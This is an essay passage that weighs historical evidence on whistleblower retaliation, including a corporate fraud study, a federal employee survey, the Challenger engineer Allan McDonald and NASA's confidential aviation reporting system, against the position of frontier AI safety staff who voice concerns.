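Older industries offer a rough idea of how employers treat people who reveal something damaging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, excluded those that were dismissed or settled for small sums, and traced who first revealed each alleged fraud. Employees were the first to do so in about 17% of the cases that the economists could attribute to someone outside top management. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had had their responsibilities significantly changed.

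We can infer little from that bleak figure about the typical dissenter. It is based on the allegations of at most a few dozen people who exposed frauds serious enough to produce large lawsuits. Employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem wouldn't appear in the sample. Exposing fraud also differs from warning of danger, because an executive who has committed fraud may go to prison if the truth comes out. Many frontier AI staff, by contrast, criticise conduct that is legal and that their leaders openly discuss.

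The economists also found that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. So a large enough reward can get some employees to speak up despite fear of retaliation. AI safety staff mostly face the opposite incentive, because much of their wealth is tied to the company's success.

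Broader surveys find less retaliation. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees. Among those who thought they had been identified as having reported wrongdoing, about a third said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. The survey included minor matters and people who aren't publicly known, so it is probably closer to everyday experience than the fraud study is, although civil servants are harder to fire than OpenAI's researchers.

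Together, these figures suggest that a company's response depends heavily on how much damage the report does. This is consistent with the worked example, in which opportunistic companies tolerate dissent that does them little harm but punish dissent that does more.

An employer can quickly change how it treats a dissenter once punishing him threatens its business, as happened after the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued that the cold might make the boosters' seals fail. Managers heard them out but overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign the recommendation to launch, told the presidential commission about the argument, and Thiokol moved him to a lesser job. After members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, the company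 promoted him and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters.

Thiokol tolerated the engineers' objections while they were internal, punished McDonald when he disclosed them to investigators, and rewarded him when Congress made it worse for the company not to. It could have done all this without his managers changing their opinion of him.

Aviation collects safety warnings in a way that depends less on employers' goodwill. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA generally doesn't fine or suspend people for accidental, non-criminal violations that they report within ten days. An airline could still punish an employee if it worked out who had written a report, but NASA removes names before sharing reports. Frontier AI has no equivalent on that scale, and a researcher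 who wants to warn the industry about a near miss usually needs her company's permission to publish.
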